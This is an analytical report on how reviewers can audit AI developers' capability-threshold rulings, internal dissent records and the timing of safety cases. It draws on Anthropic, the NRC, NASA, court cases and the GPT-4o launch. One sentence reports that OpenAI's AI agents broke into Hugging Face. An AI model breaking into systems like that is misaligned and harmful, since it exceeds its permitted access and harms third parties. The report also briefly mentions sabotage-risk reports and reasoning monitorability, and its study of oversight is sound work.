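### Checking one ruling: Anthropic's threshold for AI research

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed "AI R&D-4", the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic admitted that this threshold was becoming harder to rule out and that doing so required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The decision about the threshold therefore mattered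 less, because Anthropic did some of the work that crossing it would have required.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Under the current version, a model crosses the AI research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress accelerates dramatically, automated research is plausibly a major cause, and even greater acceleration is likely to follow.

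"Dramatic" means double the usual rate of progress. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, which makes a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling that rate means an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), because one year has to bring two years' progress. Progress must be at double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models.

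The bar therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the fastest earlier period had brought a twelvefold yearly improvement instead of a ninefold one, the bar would rise from 81 to 144. A reviewer would want the measurements behind the baseline, a list of the model generations Anthropic considered, and any drafts that used different generations.

The July revision settled another difficult case. Suppose progress would have slowed to a threefold yearly improvement without AI's help, but AI kept it at ninefold. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold improvement is two threefold improvements in a row, yet the overall pace would be no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, because the trend might simply continue and the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. That reason is coherent,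 but the decision also rules out a reading under which a model would cross more easily. A reviewer should ask for the proposal for the change, the comments on it and any estimate of AI's contribution that staff had at the time. If an estimate already implied a crossing under the looser reading, the reviewer would need to ask whether it prompted the revision. The policy requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to propose such changes and the board to approve them, so these papers should be easy to find.

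The ruling also affects the reviewer's access. Anthropic must complete a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed this threshold and the public version has significant redactions. Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been crossed, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review in any case. A ruling of "not crossed" can therefore remove the required outside review that might have challenged it, so there is good reason to ask for the records behind such rulings.

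### When the evidence is a staff survey

A developer may also ask its own staff whether a model can do their work. The staff know the work well, but the result depends on whom the developer asks and how it handles unexpected answers.

Suppose Larkfield has a threshold for automated research and asks twenty researchers whether its new model could replace a junior colleague. Six answer yes. The head of safety talks to those six, and five say they misread the question and change their answers. Larkfield then reports in its threshold determination that nineteen of twenty researchers answered no.

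That count may be accurate, but nobody went back to the fourteen who first answered no. If five of them had also misread the question and meant yes, the correct number of yes answers would be six, the same as in the first round. Larkfield checked only the answers that pointed to a crossing, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction. The six may also have felt some pressure to change their answers, since the person asking was a senior manager who had to rule on the threshold before a launch.

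Readers could not learn any of this from the published figure of nineteen out of twenty. To test the figure, a reviewer would need the wording of the question, the method of choosing the twenty, both rounds of answers and the messages that the head of safety sent to the six. It would also help to know whether Larkfield had decided in advance how many yes answers would count as a crossing, because otherwise it could have explained away almost any result.

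Larkfield could provide most of this without identifying anyone. A spreadsheet could list each person's role, first answer, final answer and reason for any change. The reviewer could then privately ask a few people from both groups a clearer version of the question and compare their answers with the spreadsheet.

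## How an objection should be recorded and answered

A reviewer who asks an AI developer for objections and replies can see only those that someone wrote down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and NASA both have formal procedures for internal dissent that require managers to respond. Their rules, and the gaps in them, help determine what an AI developer should record about an objection.

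### Objecting to a draft at the NRC

The NRC's non-concurrence process lets staff formally refuse to sign off on a draft. The agency created the process in 2006 to replace procedures that varied by office, according to an NRC post that Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire republished as *Improving NRC's Internal Processes* (2014).

Under the NRC's (2020) directive, employees may file an objection to a draft if they wrote, contributed to or reviewed it, or are on its list of approvers. Other employees need a manager's permission, and contractors may not file. The employee normally has to try an informal discussion first. If that fails, the employee fills in a form with the reasons for objecting, the likely effect on the agency's work and a proposed alternative, usually within five business days of announcing the objection.

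The manager above the person who will sign the document is normally responsible for answering the objection. If the objector has asked for a written evaluation, a coordinator summarizes the objection, the objector corrects the summary, and the agreed version goes on the form with its date. The coordinator then explains what the agency did about the objection, or why it did nothing, in enough detail for an independent reader to follow. The form goes back to everyone on the approval list, and people who have already approved the document may change their minds. Except in rare cases, the signer has to wait until all this is finished.

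When such a document goes up to the commissioners, the form must go with it. In a recent paper on reactor inspections, the NRC's staff told the commissioners about an objection to how inspectors screen out minor problems, and attached the objection and the manager's response in a non-public enclosure. The commissioners approved the staff's proposal on March 25, 2026, and gave directions for revising the screening criteria, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Outsiders can therefore confirm that the commissioners received the objection, but cannot read it themselves.

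NRC staff can normally read completed forms. To see them, members of the public can file a freedom of information request or wait for managers to approve a release. The US Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, publishes some of its reviewers' disagreements.

The official document can still give a false impression of agreement. An employee who disagrees may ask to come off the approval list instead of filing an objection, and the agency then deletes their entry from the official copy. If an objector is eventually satisfied, the final document does not mention the objection, though the form is kept. A reviewer at an AI developer should therefore ask whether anyone came off the approval list before the decision.

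### Objecting to a settled position at the NRC

Once the NRC has issued a document, an employee or contractor who still disagrees can file a Differing Professional Opinion. The NRC (2023) requires the objector to identify the disputed position, explain why it matters for safety and describe what could happen if the agency does not change it.

A panel, normally of three people, reviews the case. The objector can suggest members, and the panel should normally include one of the people suggested. Panel members should have no authority over the objector and, as far as possible, should not have helped form the disputed position. The panel and the objector agree on a summary of the issues. The panel interviews whomever it needs to and writes a report. It should not consider the objector's motives or qualifications.

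The panel only advises, and the head of the office or region that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision. Employees, but not contractors, can appeal within 15 business days to the agency's executive director, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. There is no further appeal.

During the review, only people who need the records can see them. Afterward the NRC lists the closed case on an internal website and keeps the file for 30 years. An employee who wants anonymity can ask a manager to file on their behalf, although the agency does not guarantee it.

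### Delay, use and fear of reprisal

The 2023 directive set targets of 135 business days for deciding a Differing Professional Opinion and 77 for an appeal. Non-concurrences have historically taken 59 business days. In March 2026 the NRC cut its targets to between 11 and 21 business days for Differing Professional Opinions and between 11 and 15 for non-concurrences, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff who handle an objection will now work on nothing else until they finish, and a screening tool will rank each objection by safety significance. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had recommended matching the response to the significance of the issue.

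Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the reviews would remain as thorough. There is little evidence for this so far, since the agency had tried the new process on only two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days. Ranking by significance also has a weakness, because the objector and the manager may be disagreeing about how much the problem matters.

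AI developers have good reason to want objections reviewed quickly. The engineer at Larkfield, the invented developer from the earlier sections, objected eleven days before launch. A review of 59 business days would have taken almost twelve weeks, so Larkfield would have had to postpone the launch by months or release the model before anyone had answered the objection.

King said that staff use the two NRC procedures about ten times a year or fewer, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. Supervisors may be settling most disagreements informally, or employees may be afraid to file. The NRC commissioned a study of reprisal and chilling effects, dated June 2018, which both directives cite among the reasons for their revision. Both directives prohibit reprisals, and the non-concurrence directive adds that managers should not hold objectors responsible for delays. The NRC inspector general's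 earlier *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* recommended that managers define what they expected of the process and explain it to staff. Even with good rules, a reviewer cannot tell how many people keep quiet, and so should not treat a developer's empty objection file as evidence of agreement.

### NASA's Formal Dissent

NASA (2013) traces its protection of dissenting opinions to the investigation of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke apart on its return to Earth in 2003, killing all seven people aboard. The investigators recommended an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs. NASA's version, called Technical Authority, consists of engineering, safety and medical staff whose funding and reporting lines are separate from those of the projects they oversee. Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) explained to colleagues at NASA's Goddard center, in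 *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, that these staff also guide dissenters through the Formal Dissent process.

Under NASA's (2020) governance handbook, a person who disagrees with a decision can either support it fully anyway or raise a Formal Dissent, which they must specifically ask to have recorded. Anyone may raise one, regardless of seniority. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on, along with their positions, reasons and recommendations, and present them together to the next level of management. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* notes that this preparation makes the higher-level decision more efficient even if it does not resolve the disagreement.

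A dissatisfied dissenter can appeal one level at a time, up to the head of NASA. Managers who reject a dissent must explain why to the dissenter and to the managers above them. The handbook calls for a "timely" decision but sets no number of days, and its section on dissent has no rule about who may read the record. A NASA memo required each center to keep a list of dissents with their current status, and to report every dissent at least two management levels above the original decision. An AI developer could easily keep a similar list, and a reviewer could use it to see which objections had reached senior managers.

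NASA's dissent process has had problems. *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records a decision to improve it, and NASA (2018) followed with a plan to tell staff how to take a dissent to higher levels. Hyde and colleagues described "churn", which most often arises when a program has accepted a risk and people still strongly disagree, but nobody has filed a dissent that would force a resolution. In *Dissenting Opinions*, NASA's safety office warns that technically sound objections have failed to reach decision-makers before accidents, as happened with the 1986 Challenger launch, and urges managers to seek out dissent.

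### What AI developers have in place

Anthropic's system for anonymous reports and OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy are mainly useful to employees who think someone has broken a rule. Larkfield's engineer thought the test had been too short, but did not think anyone had broken a rule, and the head of safety had applied the policy correctly to the test results. An employee with this kind of objection needs something more like the NRC's non-concurrence process. OpenAI's procedure for training runs comes closer, since it requires a written dissent and a response, but it assigns the dissent to one colleague.

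Anthropic went further in public on October 28, 2025, when it released its first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), together with a review by METR and an internal one. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by the report's lead author, the team had access to all the information the report's authors had, checked the facts and reanalyzed many of the results. The team disputed some of the report's framing but agreed that the risk was very low. Bowman and colleagues write that both reviews raised doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

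Anthropic (2025) finished the main draft on August 20 and the final version, edited in response to the reviews, on October 26. Bowman and colleagues also report that they substantially revised their threat models, which describe how an AI model might cause harm, and that the work supported training changes meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. But they credit these results to the drafting process and both reviews together, so outsiders can't tell how much the internal criticism achieved by itself.

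The authors did not accept every concern. They thought more time might have resolved some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus. Their announcement does not identify the concerns they rejected or explain why they rejected them, which is the information a reviewer would most want. METR could at least check the published internal review against an unredacted draft.

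Little depended on this report, because Anthropic had already deployed the model it mainly concerned, Claude Opus 4, and had ruled that the model was below the capability threshold at which its policy would require such a report. Anthropic published the internal team's criticism of the report, which was a practice exercise. The same team had also assessed the evidence for the threshold ruling, but Anthropic shared that assessment only with METR.

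### The minimum record

An objection and its answer can fit on one page with six entries. The NRC's form and NASA's joint statement cover most of them. The table shows what Larkfield's page might have looked like if the company had asked its head of research, who had no part in the threshold determination, to answer the engineer.

| Entry | Why it matters | Larkfield's record |
|---|---|---|
| Claim objected to | Keeps the answer on the point in dispute | The determination of March 4 that the model has not reached the hacking threshold |
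| Evidence | Lets someone else check the objection | Test logs show that three of the eight failed attempts were still making progress at the eight-hour limit. If they had succeeded, the count would be seven |
| Requested change | Makes clear what would satisfy the objector | Rerun the test with a two-day limit before release |
| Named respondent | Shows whether the respondent is judging their own work | Head of research |
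| Reasoned answer | Lets a reader check why the objection failed or succeeded | Rejected on March 11. Two of the three attempts had already set off alarms, and a real defender would have locked the intruder out. At most one more could have succeeded, making five, and the threshold is six. The engineer still objects because the policy counts break-ins whether or not an alarm sounds |
| Whether the final decision-maker saw it | Shows how far the warning traveled | The chief executive read the objection and the answer on March 12, before signing |

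This answer is better than the head of safety's reply in the original story because a reviewer could look for the two alarms in the test logs. The page also reduces the dispute to whether a break-in counts if a defender would have noticed it. Larkfield's policy does not mention alarms, so the engineer's reading of it is better. A reviewer might reasonably conclude that the chief executive approved the release by interpreting the threshold generously.

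The record should include the engineer's final position, because an answer alone can make the objection look resolved. The cover sheet of the NRC's form has a box for this, with separate options for objectors who now agree, who still object, and who accept some of the changes but still object.

### How dissent procedures fail

A summary can weaken an objection even if every word is true. Telling Larkfield's chief executive that "an engineer would like longer tests" would have left out that longer tests might reverse the threshold determination. The NRC and NASA reduce this risk by giving the objector a say in the wording. An employee under pressure may still accept a weak summary, so a reviewer should also ask for the original message.

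Objections can also arrive too late to affect the decision. After an emergency diesel generator exploded at the Palo Verde nuclear plant, the NRC allowed a reactor to run for up to 62 days with only one such generator. Lochbaum's *NRC's Decision Making* (2017) describes how agency staff challenged the approval through Differing Professional Opinions. A review that took the full 135 business days of the 2023 target would last about three times as long as that permission. Larkfield's engineer objected late after learning of the determination from the minutes of the meeting that relied on it. Larkfield could have avoided this by sending the draft determination to its testers before the committee met. A late objection may still be worth recording, because it can lead to a new test or change how the company judges its next model.

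In the original Larkfield story, the head of safety both wrote the determination and rejected the objection to it. People in that position may answer honestly, but to agree with the objector they have to admit their own mistake. The NRC's rules only partly solve this problem. A non-concurrence goes to a manager above the signer, but a Differing Professional Opinion is usually decided by the head of the office that issued the disputed document, who can disregard the panel. The appeal is therefore an important safeguard. If a small AI developer has no senior person who stayed out of the decision, a board member or an outside expert could write the answer.

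A company might also stage dissent by appointing a critic, collecting some mild criticism and citing it as proof of vigorous debate. Appointed critics can still be valuable, since disagreeing takes less courage when it is part of the job. To check whether dissent is real, a reviewer can ask for examples of objections that delayed a launch, led to another test or changed a decision. A company with no examples may only have received weak objections, so the reviewer would also have to read several of its answers to objections and ask the objectors in private whether they had expected anyone to change the company's plans.

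## Telling whether the safety argument came before or after the decision

An argument's date does not affect whether it is true. If a developer approves a model on Monday and writes the safety case on Tuesday, the model is as safe as it would have been if the safety case had come first. On this view, a reviewer should judge the safety case on its evidence, regardless of when it was written.

Whether a safety argument was written before or after the decision affects how far it should persuade someone who cannot see all the evidence behind it. People defending a settled decision tend to cite the results that favor it and omit the rest, and they may set the passing threshold after seeing the results. They can do this without being dishonest. Barrett and colleagues warn that confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, can weaken the safety cases that developers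 write for themselves.

Passed tests are weaker evidence of safety when the developer chooses which ones to publish after seeing the results. Suppose a safe model passes each test 90% of the time, a dangerous model passes each 50% of the time, and the tests are independent. If the developer picks five tests in advance, a safe model passes all five 59% of the time and a dangerous one 3%, so five passes are about 19 times as likely if the model is safe. If the developer instead runs ten tests and publishes five that the model passed, a safe model almost always passes at least five, and a dangerous one does so 62% of the time. The five published passes are then only 1.6 times as likely if the model is safe.

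A reviewer who could see all ten results could count the failures, and the date of the argument would hardly matter. The order of events is therefore most informative when the developer chooses what reviewers see. It also helps reviewers judge whether the developer's procedure would have stopped a dangerous model, which they could not determine even from a complete set of test results.

### Stated reasons and real reasons in US law

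American courts face a similar problem when they review the decisions of federal agencies. Under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a court judges an agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. If an agency bans a product for a bad reason, its lawyers cannot defend the ban in court with a good reason they thought of later.

The Chenery rule excludes reasons that appear after the decision, but not reasons that officials wrote down in time and did not really hold. Courts rarely look for such reasons, because questioning officials' motives intrudes on another branch of government. The U.S. Supreme Court made an exception in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).

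In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. States, cities and campaign groups sued. The government gave the trial court its file on the decision, including the Justice Department's letter. Soon afterward it added a memo in which Ross admitted he had asked whether the department would make the request. The challengers argued that the file was incomplete, and the two sides agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material.

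Those pages show a different order of events. Ross began working toward a citizenship question about a week after taking office, and nothing from that time mentioned the Voting Rights Act. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question but thought the job was to "find the best rationale". The director tried the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Justice Department, without success. The Justice Department's civil rights staff became interested only after Ross contacted the attorney general. Commerce staff and advisers then contributed heavily to the letter asking their own department to add the question. The Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of meeting the Justice Department's need, but the Justice Department declined.

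The court concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back to the Commerce Department. Four justices joined Chief Justice John Roberts in this part of the opinion, according to Willamette Law Online's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The court had also found that the evidence before Ross was enough to support the decision. So an argument can be good enough to justify a decision even if it isn't why anyone made it.

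The majority accepted that officials may take office with firm preferences, ask other agencies for support and have lawyers look for a legal basis. It found no single step improper and relied on the pattern as a whole. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for three of the dissenters, thought the evidence proved at most that Ross had favored the question from the start. He warned that opponents can accuse almost any official of hiding a motive, and that courts would face endless disputes over such accusations.

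Thomas's warning applies fairly strongly to AI developers, since nearly all of them want to launch their models. A reviewer who treated that wish as proof of a contrived argument would fail nearly every company. In the census case, the search for a reason was much stronger evidence than the wish itself. The equivalent at a developer might be a message in which someone asks which tests would support a launch in March, or a series of drafts whose main argument keeps changing while the conclusion stays the same.

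The court's doctrine governs federal agencies, so a reviewer of a private company can use only its method. The reviewer can also accept weaker proof, because the reviewer would usually just give the safety case less weight, not overturn a decision.

### Nimrod and the assumed answer

A safety argument can be written before the formal approval but after everyone has already reached a conclusion. In 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the organizational causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

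The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, which describes a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not disclose the scale of this at handover meetings in 2004. The fire hazard that would destroy XV230 was in both groups, and the ministry team later rated it "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports.

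In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that safety cases tend to be self-fulfilling. He said the people writing them argue that a machine is safe when they should be asking how it might not be, and give the answer the customer wants. He had recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" for this reason. He also passed on a warning from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two specialists at the University of York, that it is counterproductive to try to "reverse engineer" a safety case that should have existed during development. Kelly had separately described the "apologetic safety case", in which the writers admit that something doesn't quite work and then explain why this is acceptable, to avoid a redesign.

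The Nimrod safety case was finished the year before the fire, so dates alone would not have exposed the problem. A reviewer would have learned more by checking which hazards were still open at approval, or by asking the approvers which reports they had read. Haddon-Cave complained that auditors of safety cases look at process and neglect substance. A check on the order of events can fail in the same way, because a reviewer could have dated every Nimrod document correctly and still missed the hazard from the pipe.

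Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable", and the review concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss of XV230. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) likewise says that safety cases are crucial, but only when people use them effectively, and describes current practice across industry as mixed.

### COMPare and the moving target

Medical researchers have measured how often published clinical trials report different outcomes from the ones registered at the start. Before a trial begins, its investigators are supposed to enter the outcomes they will measure into a public register that dates each entry. Otherwise they could measure twenty things and present the two that improved as the point of the trial.

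*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction letter. The trials' investigators correctly reported 76% of their registered primary (main) outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying so, an average of 5.4 per trial.

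The team counted a changed outcome as correct if the paper declared the change, since there are often good reasons to make one. The team also declared the two outcomes it added to its own study. Where investigators had edited a register entry, the team looked up the last version from before the trial began.

These figures count discrepancies and do not measure bias. The team did not judge motives or ask whether the changes harmed patients. It cited a 2015 systematic review of eight studies on the effect of switching, which found that switching favored statistically significant results in half the trials. That figure may be too low, because outsiders often could not see everything the investigators had measured.

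A public register allowed outsiders to detect the switching, though it did not stop it. Getting the errors corrected was harder. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. A register of AI capability thresholds would likewise need someone to compare the entries with later rulings, with the right to publish what they found.

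### The chronology test at Larkfield

The chronology test compares the dates of a safety argument and its evidence with the date of the decision. Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, published its safety case on March 20. Suppose the safety case cites nine items of evidence for the claim that the model is below the hacking threshold, and eleven for the claim that Larkfield's monitoring would catch customers who misuse the model.

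| Date | Event | Cited items in existence |
|---|---|---|
| January 12 | The sales team picks March 20 as the launch date | 0 |
| January 30 | Staff finish two reports on monitoring of the previous model | 2 |
| February 20 | Larkfield promises a large customer access on March 20 | 2 |
| March 2 | The testing team delivers its evaluation summary and five test logs | 8 |
| March 6 | The committee votes four to one for release | 8 |
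| March 12 | The chief executive gives the last sign-off | 8 |
| March 13–18 | Staff run nine monitoring tests and collect three expert opinions | 20 |
| March 20 | Larkfield releases the model and publishes the safety case | 20 |

The reviewer first identifies the point of commitment, after which nobody could easily have called off the launch. This may be well before the formal approval. The sales team's January date was only a plan. The February 20 promise to the customer could have been a commitment if Larkfield owed a $3 million refund for any delay. If the contract allowed a delay for safety reasons at no cost, the decision was probably still open until March 12. The count is 2 of 20 items using the earlier date and 8 using the later one. When the right date is uncertain, the reviewer should report both.

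The next job is to date each item. The date should be when the testers got the result rather than when someone wrote it up, since a report from March 15 may describe a test from February. The metadata that a computer stores with a file usually includes when someone created and last changed it, but copying the file may reset these dates. Version histories, emails with the file attached and the testing system's logs are good cross-checks.

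References to approvals also need tracing. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that chief executive Sam Altman once told her incorrectly that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board. Whether or not her account is accurate, a note that "legal has approved" is not evidence that the lawyers approved, so the reviewer should find the lawyers' own record or ask them.

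If March 12, the date of the last sign-off, is taken as the decision date, 8 of Larkfield's 20 items (40%) came before the decision. These include 6 of the 9 items on the hacking threshold but only 2 of the 11 on monitoring. Larkfield's policy allowed release with ordinary safeguards once the model was below the threshold, so the approvers may have relied on the threshold claim alone. The nine later monitoring tests cannot have influenced them. A fair finding would be that the threshold argument came before the decision and that Larkfield assembled most of the monitoring argument afterward.

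An early date shows only that someone could have used the evidence, and the approvers may not have received all eight early items. The chief executive's papers included the evaluation summary but not the five test logs or the two January reports.

The three experts each conclude that a real network would catch an intruder who needed more than eight hours. Their opinions support the answer the head of safety gave the engineer on March 10, but the safety case does not mention the engineer's objection. A reviewer should ask how many experts Larkfield consulted. If it asked eight and cited only the three who agreed, their opinions are much weaker evidence.

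The reviewer then compares the wording of the threshold before and after the results came in. Larkfield's policy required six break-ins out of twelve and set no time limit. If the version history shows that someone added "within eight hours" on March 10, the day after the engineer objected, the new wording might be sensible, but it would also have settled the dispute in the company's favor after the results were known. In that case, Larkfield should have declared the change and applied both versions to the model.

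A review means little unless the company could have decided not to deploy. Signs that it could have include a budget for a later launch, a draft announcement of a delay, or a named person with the power to stop the release. Larkfield's records suggest that not deploying wasn't a real option. The head of safety refused a rerun that could have reversed the threshold determination, partly because it would have delayed the launch. Larkfield ran the monitoring tests before March 20, so a bad result could in principle have stopped the release, but nobody had the job of reopening the decision. If the chief executive had signed on condition that the model pass those tests, they would have been part of the decision.

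Finally, the reviewer counts how often past reviews changed a launch. Suppose Larkfield has reviewed nine earlier models and released all nine on schedule. If an honest review would change one launch in ten, the chance of nine launches in a row without a change is 39%, so the record proves almost nothing. If an honest review would change one in three, the chance is below 3%, and the record looks suspicious. The reviewer therefore needs to estimate roughly how risky the models were before drawing a conclusion. The count of changed launches should include those that went ahead with fewer users or stronger safeguards, and the reviewer should allow for teams that fix problems early because they expect a strict review.

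### GPT-4o's launch party

OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, the *Washington Post* reported, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that the company had invited employees to a launch party before safety testing began. Three people familiar with the matter said that some safety staff had felt pressure to hurry the tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." According to the article, the testers compressed their work into a single week despite complaints from employees.

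OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Held added that OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. A representative of the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, said a week had been enough, but the timing had been "squeezed" and this was not the best way to do it. The representative described a "fallback plan" agreed with company leaders in April. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

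The launch date matters more than the party, because the testers had to fit their work around it. The team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group beforehand that it would have limited time to study the results. The party, though memorable, is probably the least informative detail, since companies plan celebrations early and can cancel them cheaply.

The fallback plan is the best evidence in OpenAI's favor, because it means the results could have changed which model the company released. But under the plan, the company would have launched a model either way. Whether that was reasonable depends on how thoroughly the team had tested the earlier version. A reviewer would want the plan in writing, the date the Safety Advisory Group received the results, and the time between that date and the approval. The article dates the plan to April but gives no date for the results.

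OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, its public report on the model's safety, describes how the company assesses and reduces risks before deployment. This fits both accounts, because nobody disputes that the tests came before the launch. The employees expected the model to pass but complained that OpenAI treated the testing as an afterthought. On the public evidence, the launch date shaped the safety work, but nothing suggests that OpenAI invented its safety argument afterward.

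Later lawsuits go further, though their claims are allegations by people suing the company. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, complaints from November 2025 allege that Altman moved the launch to May 13 to beat a Google announcement on May 14. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) alleges that Altman personally overruled the safety team and compressed months of testing into a week. The Carrier complaint also repeats a remark about the party from the *Post*'s article, so a reviewer should not count the two as separate sources for it.

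OpenAI's record has changed since 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company delayed its model Astra in August 2026 over fears that hackers could use it to overwhelm cyber defenders. This delay and the two that the board's safety committee formally requested show that safety concerns have sometimes affected OpenAI's launch plans. But the Astra delay came only weeks after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so it is weaker evidence of how OpenAI decides when it is under less scrutiny.

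### Innocent explanations

Many safety cases will be dated after the launch decision for harmless reasons. Staff often discuss an argument for weeks and write it up properly only once the launch is certain. The reviewer can look for the same reasoning in earlier slides, emails or meeting notes, though some of these may no longer exist, and can also ask the participants.

Evidence added after the decision can also be a sign of care. Haddon-Cave criticized safety cases that sit on a shelf and wanted them to be "living" documents. A developer that keeps testing after approval should add the new results to its safety case, and should not be penalized for doing so. It only has to label the results as later additions, so that readers don't assume the approvers had them.

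Thresholds sometimes need rewording because a test exposes an ambiguity nobody had foreseen. A company may also set a launch date before testing because it expects the model to pass, which is sensible if the last three versions passed easily and the new one is only slightly more capable. The reviewer can check whether anyone wrote down that expectation and what the company planned to do if it proved wrong.

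### Faked chronologies and how to prevent them

A developer that expects the test can prepare for it. The crudest method is to backdate a document by changing a computer's clock or editing the metadata. This is risky if the reviewer can compare several systems, because an email server or a backup may show a different date. A more careful developer could write two threshold determinations before the results arrive, one for each possible conclusion, and later show only the one it used. It could also test the model privately, choose a threshold the model passes, and announce that threshold before an official test. It could pad its record with trivial delays, or list "do not deploy" as an option in every committee paper without considering it.

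Sealed timestamps make backdating much harder. The developer runs a file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can practically work backward from the string to the contents. The developer sends the string to an outside party, who records when it arrived. Later, the developer shows the file to a reviewer, who repeats the calculation. If the strings match, the file existed in exactly that form by the recorded date. For a short document, such as a one-word ruling, the developer should add random text before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could hash "yes" and "no" and see which string matched.

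The outside party learns nothing confidential, so the developer gives up little by sealing a document. But a seal does not prove that anyone read the document, or that the developer did not seal five other versions on the same day. To reveal other versions, the outside party can number every string it receives, and the developer can agree to account for all of them, so that a missing draft would show up as a missing number.

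Registering thresholds in advance protects against changing them to fit the results, provided that the entry is specific. It should give the test, the time limit, the number of attempts, the pass mark, the person who will judge the result and the consequence of each result. The developer should file it before the model is ready to test, and give the reviewer automatic logs of every run, including informal ones, so that the reviewer can see any undisclosed practice runs. The developer could still change the threshold later, but would have to declare the change and give reasons, as trial investigators are supposed to.

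Registration would also have helped Larkfield's engineer. If the company had filed "six of twelve networks, within eight hours" in February and shown it to the testers, the engineer could have challenged the time limit before anyone knew which result it would favor.

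## How much weight an overruled objection deserves

An objection can reach managers in time and still be wrong. People also object to sound decisions, so an overruled objection is, by itself, weak evidence that the decision was wrong. In *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020) read the agency's files on the 174 new drugs it approved from 2011 to 2015. They found a recorded disagreement in 42 files (24%). In 12 files (7%), staff had disagreed about whether to approve the drug.

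Many of the disputes concerned matters narrower than approval, such as safety warnings or the wording of a label, so few people would conclude that the agency got a quarter of its approvals wrong. Some objectors who lost the argument may also have influenced the terms of approval, since 11 of the 12 drugs whose approval was in dispute came with a requirement for further study or a plan to manage risks.

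Reviewers also tend to read the file after something has gone wrong, when an objection looks like a warning that any sensible manager would have heeded. Files on successful launches may contain similar objections, but nobody has a reason to open them.

### Hindsight

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured how much knowing the outcome affects people's judgment of a precaution. They played a half-hour recording about a city's new drawbridge to 76 Stanford undergraduates. In winter, ice or debris could jam under the bridge and flood the riverbank unless the city paid an operator $100,000 a year to watch the river and raise the bridge. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

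One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. Two other groups heard nearly identical evidence as a trial, in which the city had not hired one and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told the trial groups to estimate the chance of a flood from what the city knew when it decided. In the planning group, 6 of 25 students (24%) would have hired the operator. In the trial groups, 29 of 51 (57%) held the city responsible for not hiring one.

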